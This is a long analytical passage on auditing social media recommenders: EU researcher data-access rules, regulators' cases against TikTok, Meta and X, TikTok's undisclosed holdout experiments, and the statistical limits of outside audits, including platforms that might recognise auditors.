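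On either account, the intervention changed the policy as well as the user, which makes experiments on a learning system harder to interpret. The platform trains one model on everyone's data, so some of what it learns from treated users can reach the control group. Luo and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds. The platform can also affect results in the extension trials. X records what participants do with a rearranged feed and may send them different posts the next day, so the measured effect includes X's response.

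Even in a randomised experiment, what users watch in their feeds can't by itself show whether their preferences have shifted. Treated users watched more games, but the platform had also offered them more. They also became more likely to watch whatever the platform recommended, in almost every category, which could mean that their tastes had changed or that the system had become better at choosing videos for them. To distinguish between these explanations, the platform could show both groups an identical set of videos after the campaign and compare what they watch.

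## Researchers' legal rights to platform data

Outside audits leave open many questions that a company could answer from its own records, such as who saw which video and which test group they were in. For years, researchers could get platform data only if the company agreed, and companies have withdrawn much of what they once offered. In 2023, Twitter ended free access to its research API, an interface for downloading public posts in bulk. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) calls the result a "post-API" environment.

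Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to platforms' public data and, under stricter conditions, to some of the data that platforms don't publish.

### Two routes under Article 40

Paragraph 12 covers data publicly accessible on the platform, such as posts and their like counts. Researchers apply directly to the company and may work for a charity or other non-profit instead of a university. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and ask only for what their research needs.

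Paragraph 4 covers non-public data. Applicants must meet the same conditions, and must also belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises platforms under the DSA. If the coordinator approves, it gives them the status of "vetted researchers" and demands the data from the platform on their behalf.

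Only the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base can make that decision. For most large platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to check before applying whether public data would be enough.

Researchers can use either route only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children or people's well-being. Under the paragraph 4 route, they can also study whether a platform's measures against such risks work. A study of whether teenagers' feeds drift towards dieting videos should qualify, but a study of drift towards cooking videos probably would not. Researchers can be based outside the EU, but the risk must be in the EU, which would exclude most of the audits of American politics described earlier.

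### A request to TikTok

The rules for paragraph 4 took effect at the end of October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe an early request in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar submitted it on the day the EU's application portal opened. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and asked for posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably provide and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

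The team worked at two Dutch universities and applied through the Dutch coordinator. That coordinator could give only a non-binding opinion, because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland and the decision fell under Irish law. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, had 80 working days to decide and took about that long. On 19 February 2026 it refused the request, which had failed five of seven conditions.

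Some of the failures were easy to avoid. The researchers had not proved their university affiliation because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts. They also had not shown clearly enough that they were independent of commercial interests, that they could keep the data secure, or how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

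The regulator also found that the applicants had not adequately justified the data and time periods they wanted. This failure is harder to fix because applicants must explain why each item is necessary without having seen what the company holds. Platforms are supposed to help by publishing catalogues of their data. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS described these catalogues in a September conference talk as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

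Goanta and Iamnitchi had expected a data request to resemble a grant application. They now advise researchers to treat it as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This advice is sensible but favours large universities. A refused applicant can ask for a review within 14 days under the Irish statute reproduced in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

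### What follows an approval

If Coimisiún na Meán had approved the request, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires this document to include a summary of the data wanted, the start and end dates of access, and the technical and legal conditions for access. The coordinator publishes an overview on the portal.

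The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only on two grounds. The first is that it does not have access to the data, for example because the data does not exist or is encrypted. The second is that handing the data over would create serious security weaknesses or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. The company must also propose another way of meeting the request. Commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify tighter conditions.

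The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. If the company still objects, it has 5 working days to ask for mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 working days. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. Including the initial 80 working days, the process can take almost eight months even if everyone meets the deadlines. The coordinator can extend the first stage, and the company can go to court at any point.

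For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data without taking a copy away. Either the platform or a third party can run it. The operator must provide enough computing power and log what each researcher does. A platform that runs its own environment might therefore be able to see how researchers are testing it. The platform can't restrict the researchers' analytical software unless the reasoned request allows it.

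The coordinator monitors whether researchers keep to the terms of their access and can withdraw it at any time, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson.

### Records that would measure drift and amplification

The regulation lists examples of data that researchers can request. Several would fill gaps in the audits described earlier:

| Record | Question it could help answer |
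|---|---|
| What individual users were shown and how they responded | Did a user watch more political videos because the platform offered more, or because the user chose more of those on offer? |
| Data used to personalise recommendations | Does watch time explain why TikTok showed Democratic-seeded accounts more attacks on their own party? |
| Results of A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a feature | How much did a change in ranking alter what people saw or did? |
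| Logs of changes to moderation systems | Did the company restrict some content partway through a study, as Meta did in 2020? |

Access to a company's exposure records would improve measurements of feed drift the most, because researchers could study a random sample of all users, including those who would never donate data or answer a survey.

Test results are more useful for measuring amplification, because random assignment provides the baseline. But the right covers only data that a company already holds, so researchers can't use it to order a new experiment, and companies usually run tests to measure engagement, not political opinions. If TikTok has never run a six-month comparison of personalised and unpersonalised feeds, there are no results to request. To measure preference shift, researchers would still have to survey users or run their own trial.

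The regulation's list of examples does not include a recommender's source code or trained weights. The list is not exhaustive, so a researcher could request them, but a platform would have a strong reason to invoke trade secrets.

### The first year of requests

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, when they met the platforms to prepare for the first reasoned requests. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) says that most applications sought data from social media companies, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. The coordinators and platforms promised to cooperate.

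Four months later, according to Weller's talk, coordinators had not approved any applications under paragraph 4 and had been putting applicants through several rounds of questions before considering approval. Part of the delay came from poorly prepared applications, a fault Goanta and Iamnitchi admit in their own, and part from the concentration of work in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply through their home coordinator, which makes the first assessment. No platform had yet had to comply with a reasoned request, so it is hard to judge whether the right works. The harder test will be whether companies hand over complete and usable data.

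Researchers and platforms also disagree about what the right covers. Neither the DSA nor the regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by treating data as fixed sets of anonymised totals. This is a problem for recommender audits, because a total can stay the same while individual users' feeds change in opposite directions. Researchers have a good answer to this narrow reading, because the regulation's examples include individual exposure histories.

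TikTok has argued that loosening its safeguards to give researchers access could conflict with the GDPR. The EU's rules on data access for vetted researchers largely settle this, because they treat a platform's duty to answer a reasoned request as a legal obligation, which is a valid basis under the GDPR for sharing personal data. Researchers need their own legal basis and must assess the risks to the people in the data. TikTok raised its objection in a case about public data, where these rules do not settle the question.

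In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which could help people who audit feeds from outside. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. The guidelines add that a platform should not keep collecting data to profile users while they have that feed switched on. If platforms comply, the unprofiled feed will be a cleaner baseline for measuring amplification, although it may still contain accounts that users first found through the personalised one.

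### Enforcement

The European Commission enforces Article 40 against the largest platforms, but so far it has acted only over public data. In June 2025 it accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. That October, it announced that TikTok and Meta appeared to be denying researchers adequate access (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It suspected that burdensome procedures left researchers with partial or unreliable data (PPC Land, *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*). Meta denied breaking the law (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*).

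In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Access for researchers was one of three grounds, along with X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. The Commission objected to hurdles in X's application process and to terms of service that prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data.

The fine is small compared with the maximum, which is 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The order to change X's practices may matter more to researchers. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for giving them access (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026), so the results should be visible from mid-January 2027.

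X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. The Commission says it is ready to defend its position (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A defeat could weaken the Commission's position against other platforms.

The case against Meta has moved forward only in part. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* that Meta had made binding promises on reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions, but it announced none on researchers' access.

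Researchers may sometimes be able to go to court instead of waiting for the Commission to act. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit group Democracy Reporting International public data before Germany's election. X contested the order. Peers notes that courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue large platforms for breaching the DSA.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

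British researchers have no equivalent right. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create one through regulations requiring online services to share information with researchers studying online safety. A taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, published its final report in September 2026. It found that researchers still face significant barriers, and it set out steps towards a more secure system of access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

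In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, and the British government expects similar protections for UK users. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, warns that without access to data, nobody outside Meta may be able to establish whether these measures work. The worry is reasonable, given that the sleep reminders described earlier raised late-night use.

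Researchers in the United States have no general legal right to platform data. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first proposed in 2021, would require platforms to share data with approved researchers and protect some independent data collection from lawsuits. Congress has not passed it. Court cases can force companies to disclose internal documents, but the parties choose what to request, and many of those documents can remain sealed.

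Otherwise, American researchers depend on programmes that companies run voluntarily, such as Meta's Content Library for public posts. A company can narrow or close such a programme, and errors in its data may be hard to detect. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its US users. An Italian researcher discovered the problem by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published elsewhere.

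### Legal risks of collecting data without permission

Most of the methods in earlier sections do not need a company's cooperation, but many violate its terms of service, which commonly prohibit scraping and fake accounts. Sandvig had expected US computer-crime law to rule out many audits with simulated accounts, and later joined other researchers and journalists in challenging that law. In a 2020 case about researchers who planned to test job sites with fake profiles, a federal judge ruled that the law does not make it a crime to violate a website's terms of service. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly the next year, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

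Researchers still risk contract claims and bans. Terms that X introduced in November 2024 set damages of $15,000 for every million posts accessed beyond a limit of a million in 24 hours. A dozen accounts would stay far below that limit, but the 1,120 accounts in Morosini and colleagues' audit of X would have reached it if each had loaded about 890 posts in a day.

Consent from users has not protected researchers. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the agreement did not require Facebook to disable the accounts. A few weeks earlier, the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch had ended a study of Instagram's ranking, which also used volunteers'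 browsers, after Facebook told it that the project broke the company's terms. AlgorithmWatch said it feared a lawsuit it could not afford, though Facebook denied threatening to sue.

In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech on the platform, and accused it of scraping data in breach of contract. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even a successful defence takes money and time that few university departments have.

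In the EU, the decision against X puts researchers who scrape public posts in a much stronger legal position, if the courts uphold it. Researchers who use simulated accounts are in a weaker position, because paragraph 12 covers data that is publicly accessible on a platform, and a feed that TikTok builds for one account may not count. The vetted route gives researchers access to the company's records, but no right to run test accounts. TikTok could probably still ban those accounts, as it did during Mosnar and colleagues' audit.

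## Regulators' investigations of recommenders

A company can ban a researcher's test accounts or refuse a request for data, but it can refuse a regulator much less easily. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA and usually starts an investigation by sending the company formal requests for information. It can also inspect the company's offices and interview anyone who agrees to talk. Prighter's *Power to conduct inspections* reproduces the rule that lets inspectors enter "any premises, land and means of transport". Inspectors can also copy records and demand explanations. Even without an inspection, the Commission can order a company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, under the article reproduced in Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025).

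The Commission can also fine companies for breaching the DSA. It fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026).

With these powers, a regulator could in principle find out whether watch time explains the partisan skew in TikTok's feed, which the outside auditors could not determine. But the Commission investigates breaches of the law, and it can prove a breach without showing why a recommender behaves as it does. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

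### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken both rules. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the For You feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects like sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Someone may keep watching weight-loss videos because they are anxious about their body, and the recommender treats this as interest and shows them more.

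Officials told journalists that for the investigation they deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). One official called this the "least harmful" category of content.

That choice keeps the case focused on the recommender. The alleged harm comes from showing the same person hundreds of videos that can each stay up, whereas TikTok could answer a complaint about illegal videos by deleting them. The choice also makes the harm harder to prove, because no single video demonstrates it.

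The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and studied about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in recommender design. It concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which are meant to diversify the feed, are ineffective. It found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), this happens because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

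The button worked better for Kaplan and colleagues' simulated accounts, although topics sometimes returned once an account started watching them again. The two findings may be compatible, since a person drawn to dieting videos probably starts watching them again.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a major change, because it influenced the feed more than any other signal in Mosnar and colleagues' audit. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, points out that the Commission did not explain in its press release what the regular tests should look like, and recommends an independent audit with openly documented results.

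The Commission's conclusions are not final. TikTok called its statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how the platform works. The company can now examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie puts the maximum at about €10 billion, based on the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which implies a turnover of roughly €167 billion. This estimate is rough because ByteDance does not publish its revenue.

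### Secret tests

One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This supports a basic premise of outside auditing, that auditors can see repetition in a feed by examining the feed. The Commission could not have determined from the code alone how many dieting videos a user receives, since that also depends on the user's behaviour and the videos available.

The Commission also had TikTok's internal documents and data, so outsiders might not have been able to build the same case. The Commission has not said publicly which findings came from those records and which came from testing. TikTok's records may be especially informative about dispersion, because the company withheld some protections against repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of users.

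Officials said the Commission had spent two and a half years developing its investigative tools, and that it had to keep the specific methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. The concern is reasonable, because if TikTok knew that the test accounts watched every dieting video to the end and skipped everything else within two seconds, it could look for that pattern and give those accounts a more varied feed.

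But secrecy prevents other researchers from checking the work. Academic audits of YouTube reached different conclusions depending on the first video they played and how many recommendations they followed, and outsiders can't examine the Commission's equivalent choices. The sample of 20,000 videos is also hard to interpret, because videos from the same account are not independent. If the correlation within each account were 0.05, 20,000 videos from 20 accounts would carry about as much information as 390 independent ones, and 20,000 from 200 accounts about as much as 3,400. The Commission may also have drawn some of its videos from TikTok's data instead of from test accounts.

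TikTok's access to the file provides one check, since the company has a strong incentive to point out errors that exaggerate the problem, though not errors that understate it. If the file describes the tests, TikTok will learn the method anyway, but the public will not.

The Commission could publish its labels and video counts now and, once it has stopped using the accounts, how they behaved. Its conclusion that TikTok's tools fail is plausible, given the documents it has seen, but without those details outsiders can't tell how large the failure is.

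### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The European Commission had already issued two preliminary findings about platform design in 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) dates from February, and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) from July.

| | TikTok, February | Facebook and Instagram, July | TikTok, November |
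|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | The same features | Repeated recommendation of similar videos |
| What the company allegedly failed to assess | Minors' use at night, how often people open the app | Minors' use at night, the effects of optimising formats such as Reels | How recommendations lead users into rabbit holes |
| Changes sought | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add breaks, make the recommender less engagement-oriented | Use stated preferences, drop viewing time, improve controls, test regularly |

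In the two earlier cases, the Commission said that screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that parental controls demanded too much time or skill from parents. It based its views on the companies' risk reports, internal data and answers to its questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts. In the November case, it also used an analysis of the videos themselves. TikTok told Gizmodo that the February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". As of July, the Commission was still separately investigating possible rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

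None of the three cases has reached a final decision, and the companies could raise a serious legal objection. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that Articles 34 and 35 are too vague to support such specific demands. The two articles mention neither autoplay nor infinite scroll, so a company could say it had no way of knowing the law required it to turn them off. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular risks but has not done so for addictive design. The piece therefore treats the Meta finding mainly as an opening move in a negotiation.

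This objection is somewhat weaker against the November case, because Article 34 expressly requires platforms to consider how their recommender systems influence risks. A platform that never properly studied repeated exposure would have trouble claiming to be surprised. The objection is stronger against the demand to drop viewing time, because nothing in the DSA expressly prohibits a recommender from using it.

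The Commission fined X about seventeen months after issuing its preliminary findings. At that pace, it would reach a decision on TikTok's rabbit holes around April 2028, not counting any appeal.

### The KIDS Act proposal

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, could settle part of the legal question for children. It would bar platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals when choosing content for children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

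Because of the word "solely", a platform might comply by basing 99% of a score on watch time and 1% on a survey answer, unless the final text gives other signals a minimum weight. The feed would hardly change, and an outside auditor would struggle to detect the difference.

The proposal would also set a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026). Children between 13 and 15 could use only "mini accounts" created by their guardians, limited to an hour a day. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree.

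The DSA already requires platforms open to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security. In July 2025, the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on that duty, including advice on adapting recommender systems (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The guidelines describe measures that platforms may take, whereas the KIDS Act would turn the limit on engagement signals into a specific prohibition.

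### Risk reports and paid audits

Regulators can start with the reports that very large platforms must publish every year assessing their own systemic risks. TikTok's 2025 report covers rabbit holes under the name "Concentrated Content". The company acknowledges there that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm their well-being even if every video follows the rules.

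In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined how TikTok rated that risk. The company rated it only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. TikTok's report contains little about how often the platform recommends similar videos after a first viewing, or whether they become more extreme, so readers can't tell how much repeated exposure contributed to either rating.

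The evidence for the lower rating is also a poor fit. TikTok cites removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion deals with videos that follow the rules. TikTok reports how many people adopted the tools it offers, but not whether their feeds changed.

A better test would compare feeds with and without dispersion, and measure total exposure as well as runs of similar videos. A feed that alternates between weight loss and cooking never shows two weight-loss videos in a row, yet 100 of its first 200 videos are about weight loss. Dispersion could therefore avoid a series of similar videos, as TikTok describes, and still leave the cumulative exposure that worries the Commission.

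Even a weak report can help a regulator. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), about a December case on scam advertisements, cites a risk that remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual reports for Facebook and Instagram. A company that records a risk and does little about it gives investigators evidence against itself, but this also gives companies a reason to describe their risks vaguely.

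The DSA also requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties under the law, including the duty to assess and reduce risks. The company chooses the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result.

Scott and Jahangir reviewed the risk assessments and audits available for 2026. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's 2025 guidelines, and the documents discuss generative AI under many kinds of risk. But they do not show whether users are safe. For example, TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but does not make clear how many it carried. It would have caught about 95% of them if there were 80 million, but only about 25% if there were 300 million.

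Critics often object that the auditor checks a company against the company's own account of its risks. In its 2026 assessment, for example, X discusses AI-generated intimate images mostly as material made elsewhere, while the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images. An auditor who accepted X's description could test the listed safeguards thoroughly and still miss the most important source of the risk.

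Auditors can reject a company's reasoning, however. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would send people to less safe sites and create privacy risks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

The objection is therefore strongest where the law gives the auditor no outside standard. Auditors can use the Commission's guidelines to assess the protection of minors, but they have no comparable benchmark for repeated exposure in adults' feeds. TikTok's 2025 report does not specify how much repetition the company tolerates.

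## What tests from outside cannot establish

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could harm people who watched many of them. It did not mention that it was withholding the change from about 10% of its American users, according to a letter from two senators (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). The public learned this in August 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document from a lawsuit.

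*Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok selected the group of about 15 million people at random. According to the document, the company was balancing safety against its ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics. The test ran for up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*. TikTok's own reviewers later recommended holding out less than 1% of users for only seven days. TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its testing.

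New York's lawsuit against the company, which a judge unsealed in October, adds a second allegation, concerning "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting one's recommendations. New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave a version that did nothing to thousands of users who switched the tool on, then compared their time on the app with that of users who had the real one (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). An employee had allegedly objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control.

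TikTok broadly denies New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features. In a court filing, it confirmed that its tests may leave some traffic on "the original experience" but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users (Claims Journal, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*, 2026). The evidence for the 10% group is therefore stronger than for the placebos.

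Holdout groups are not inherently suspect, and the best measurement of amplification on Twitter came from one. But no outside audit discovered TikTok's holdout group, which the arithmetic may explain.

### The odds of noticing a holdout

Suppose a company assigns accounts at random and holds out a share $h$ of them. The chance that $n$ test accounts include none of the held-out ones is

$$(1-h)^n$$

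If 10% of accounts are held out, a set of 4 accounts running under the same settings has a 66% chance of containing no held-out accounts, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. An audit with eight such sets, or 32 accounts, has a 97% chance of containing at least one.

| Test accounts | Chance of at least one held-out account, 10% holdout | Same, 1% holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 32 | 97% | 28% |
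| 1,120 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that new accounts can enter the holdout. If the company draws the holdout only from existing users, an audit that uses new accounts will never detect it. Shrinking the holdout to 1%, as TikTok's reviewers advised, exposes fewer people but makes it harder to detect from outside.

Even when the sample includes a held-out account, auditors may not be able to recognise it. If sad videos make up 30% of the feed for three accounts and 60% for the fourth, the fourth may lack a safeguard, but it may instead have received one unlucky recommendation early on or be part of an unrelated test. Mosnar and colleagues found that even accounts set up identically can receive very different feeds. Most auditors would reasonably report the average, 37.5%, which fits neither the first three accounts nor the fourth.

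With several hundred accounts, an auditor might notice that about a tenth of them form a separate cluster. That would be good evidence of a holdout, but the auditor still would not know what the company had withheld from those accounts, or why.

Placebos are hard to detect because they can look like weak tools. A button that cuts a topic by 20 percentage points for half of the accounts and does nothing for the rest has the same average effect as one that cuts it by 10 points for every account. Only the spread of results between accounts can distinguish the two. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, TikTok's "Not Interested" button did better than skipping in 10 of 15 runs. Chance could easily explain the other five. A placebo could too, but there is no particular reason to suspect one, since New York's allegation concerns a different tool and an earlier year.

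### Reading the reward off the feed

Auditors often want to know what a recommender is trying to maximise. Even perfect records of its behaviour would leave several answers open.

Take the two posts from the earlier example of X's scoring formula, one likelier to get a like and the other likelier to get a reply. If the second ranks higher, and only likes and replies count, then

$$0.04\,w_{\text{like}} + 0.03\,w_{\text{reply}} > 0.10\,w_{\text{like}} + 0.01\,w_{\text{reply}}$$

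which simplifies to $w_{\text{reply}} > 3\,w_{\text{like}}$. The company might weight replies 4 times as heavily as likes, or 400 times. More pairs of posts would narrow the range, but this calculation needs the model's predicted probabilities, and most platforms keep those to themselves.

Recommenders that maximise different rewards can also produce the same feed. Suppose a user would watch three videos for 4, 3 and 1 minutes, and the probability of the user returning the next day would be 60%, 50% and 40% respectively. A recommender that maximises watch time and one that maximises return visits would rank these videos identically. They would give different rankings to a video that people watch to the end but that puts them off the app. To test for this difference, an auditor would need to know which videos have that effect, and the data on return visits that would identify them is in the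 company's logs.

If a recommender behaves far-sightedly, that does not prove the company trained it to do so. Some of the learners that Krueger and colleagues studied behaved that way even though they were rewarded only for immediate results.

A recommender's behaviour can still be evidence against some objectives. If it keeps offering videos that a user abandons within a second, it is probably not maximising only that user's immediate watch time. But many other objectives remain possible. This uncertainty matters most for prediction. Two rewards that lead to the same recommendations this year may lead to different ones next year, or once a regulator has banned autoplay, and the audit cannot show which one the recommender maximises.

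### A system that changes during the audit

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, YouTube's recommender learned from new events within a day. A two-week audit of a recommender that learns this quickly combines results from a dozen or more slightly different models as if they came from one.

Auditors can learn something about these changes by starting new accounts at regular intervals, as Ibrahim and colleagues did every week. If accounts with the same seeding receive different feeds in week 1 and week 10, the accounts' own histories can't be the reason. But an auditor outside the company can't tell whether the cause is a change in the model, in the videos on offer, or in the other users whose behaviour the model learns from.

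An audit's findings can also become outdated once the audit ends. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) calls one-time audits inherently limited because a platform can make its model more harmful afterwards. It recommends continuous auditing, which few research groups can pay for.

### Rare harms

If 1 user in 10,000 gets a feed that is dangerous for them, that is 100,000 people on a platform with a billion users. An audit with 32 typical accounts has a 0.3% chance of including at least one such feed, and would need about 30,000 accounts for a 95% chance.

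A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety. If none of $n$ independent accounts encounters the problem, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For an audit with 1,120 accounts, like that of Morosini and colleagues, that limit is 0.27%, or 2.7 million people on a platform with a billion users. Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 accounts on YouTube, which is enough to find a problem that affects 1 in 10,000 users if it appears quickly. But those accounts had short viewing histories, so the audit could not have found a problem that takes months to develop.

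Auditors can do much better by looking where they expect trouble:

$$P(\text{dangerous feed}) = P(\text{risky behaviour}) \times P(\text{dangerous feed} \mid \text{risky behaviour})$$

A few dozen simulated accounts that watch every sad video to the end can provide a good estimate of the risk for users who behave this way, if that risk is high. They don't show how many people behave this way. Donated user records provide some information about that, but the people in the worst state may be the least likely to donate, so estimating the number well probably requires the company's own records.

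### Platforms that recognise the auditor

Outside tests can show what users experience only if the platform treats auditors like anyone else, and it might not. TikTok bans some test accounts, so it can evidently recognise some of them. A company that recognises auditors could in principle show them a better system than its users get.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that differences between a platform's behaviour during audits and its ordinary behaviour "have been observed". Their two examples are Facebook's faulty dataset for researchers and the emergency changes that overlapped with the 2020 election experiments. Neither is good evidence that a platform changed its behaviour to deceive auditors, because Facebook admitted the error in the dataset and did not make the emergency changes only for the researchers. The theory is still useful because it identifies which audits would work even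 if the company were dishonest.

Most of it concerns systems simpler than a feed. The system gives a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a moderation filter allows a post, and the auditor measures *demographic parity*, the gap between the approval rates of two groups:

$$DP = P(\text{yes} \mid A) - P(\text{yes} \mid B)$$

One proposed safeguard is to make companies explain their decisions. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and gives a false reason. They prove that a single explanation cannot show that the service is honest, because the service can always construct one that hides the discriminatory feature. An auditor can expose the lie by finding contradictions between several explanations, but the chance of this is low in practice. A note under a video that reads "because you watched cooking" is therefore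 weak evidence about why the video appeared.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) describes an auditor who knows what family of models the company uses and keeps asking questions until every model in the family that fits the answers has nearly the same demographic parity. The company then can't switch to a much less fair model from that family without contradicting an answer it has given. But the method depends on the family being limited. Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions does better than asking at random. Large neural networks come close to being that flexible.

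Garcia Bourrée and colleagues rely instead on what the auditor knows about the right answers, such as a set of posts that any honest platform should allow. They assume the worst case, in which the platform recognises every audit question and sees them all before answering. A platform that also knows what the auditor expects can always appear both fair and honest, as long as some fair set of answers fits those expectations. A public benchmark reveals the expected answers, so it offers no protection against such a platform.

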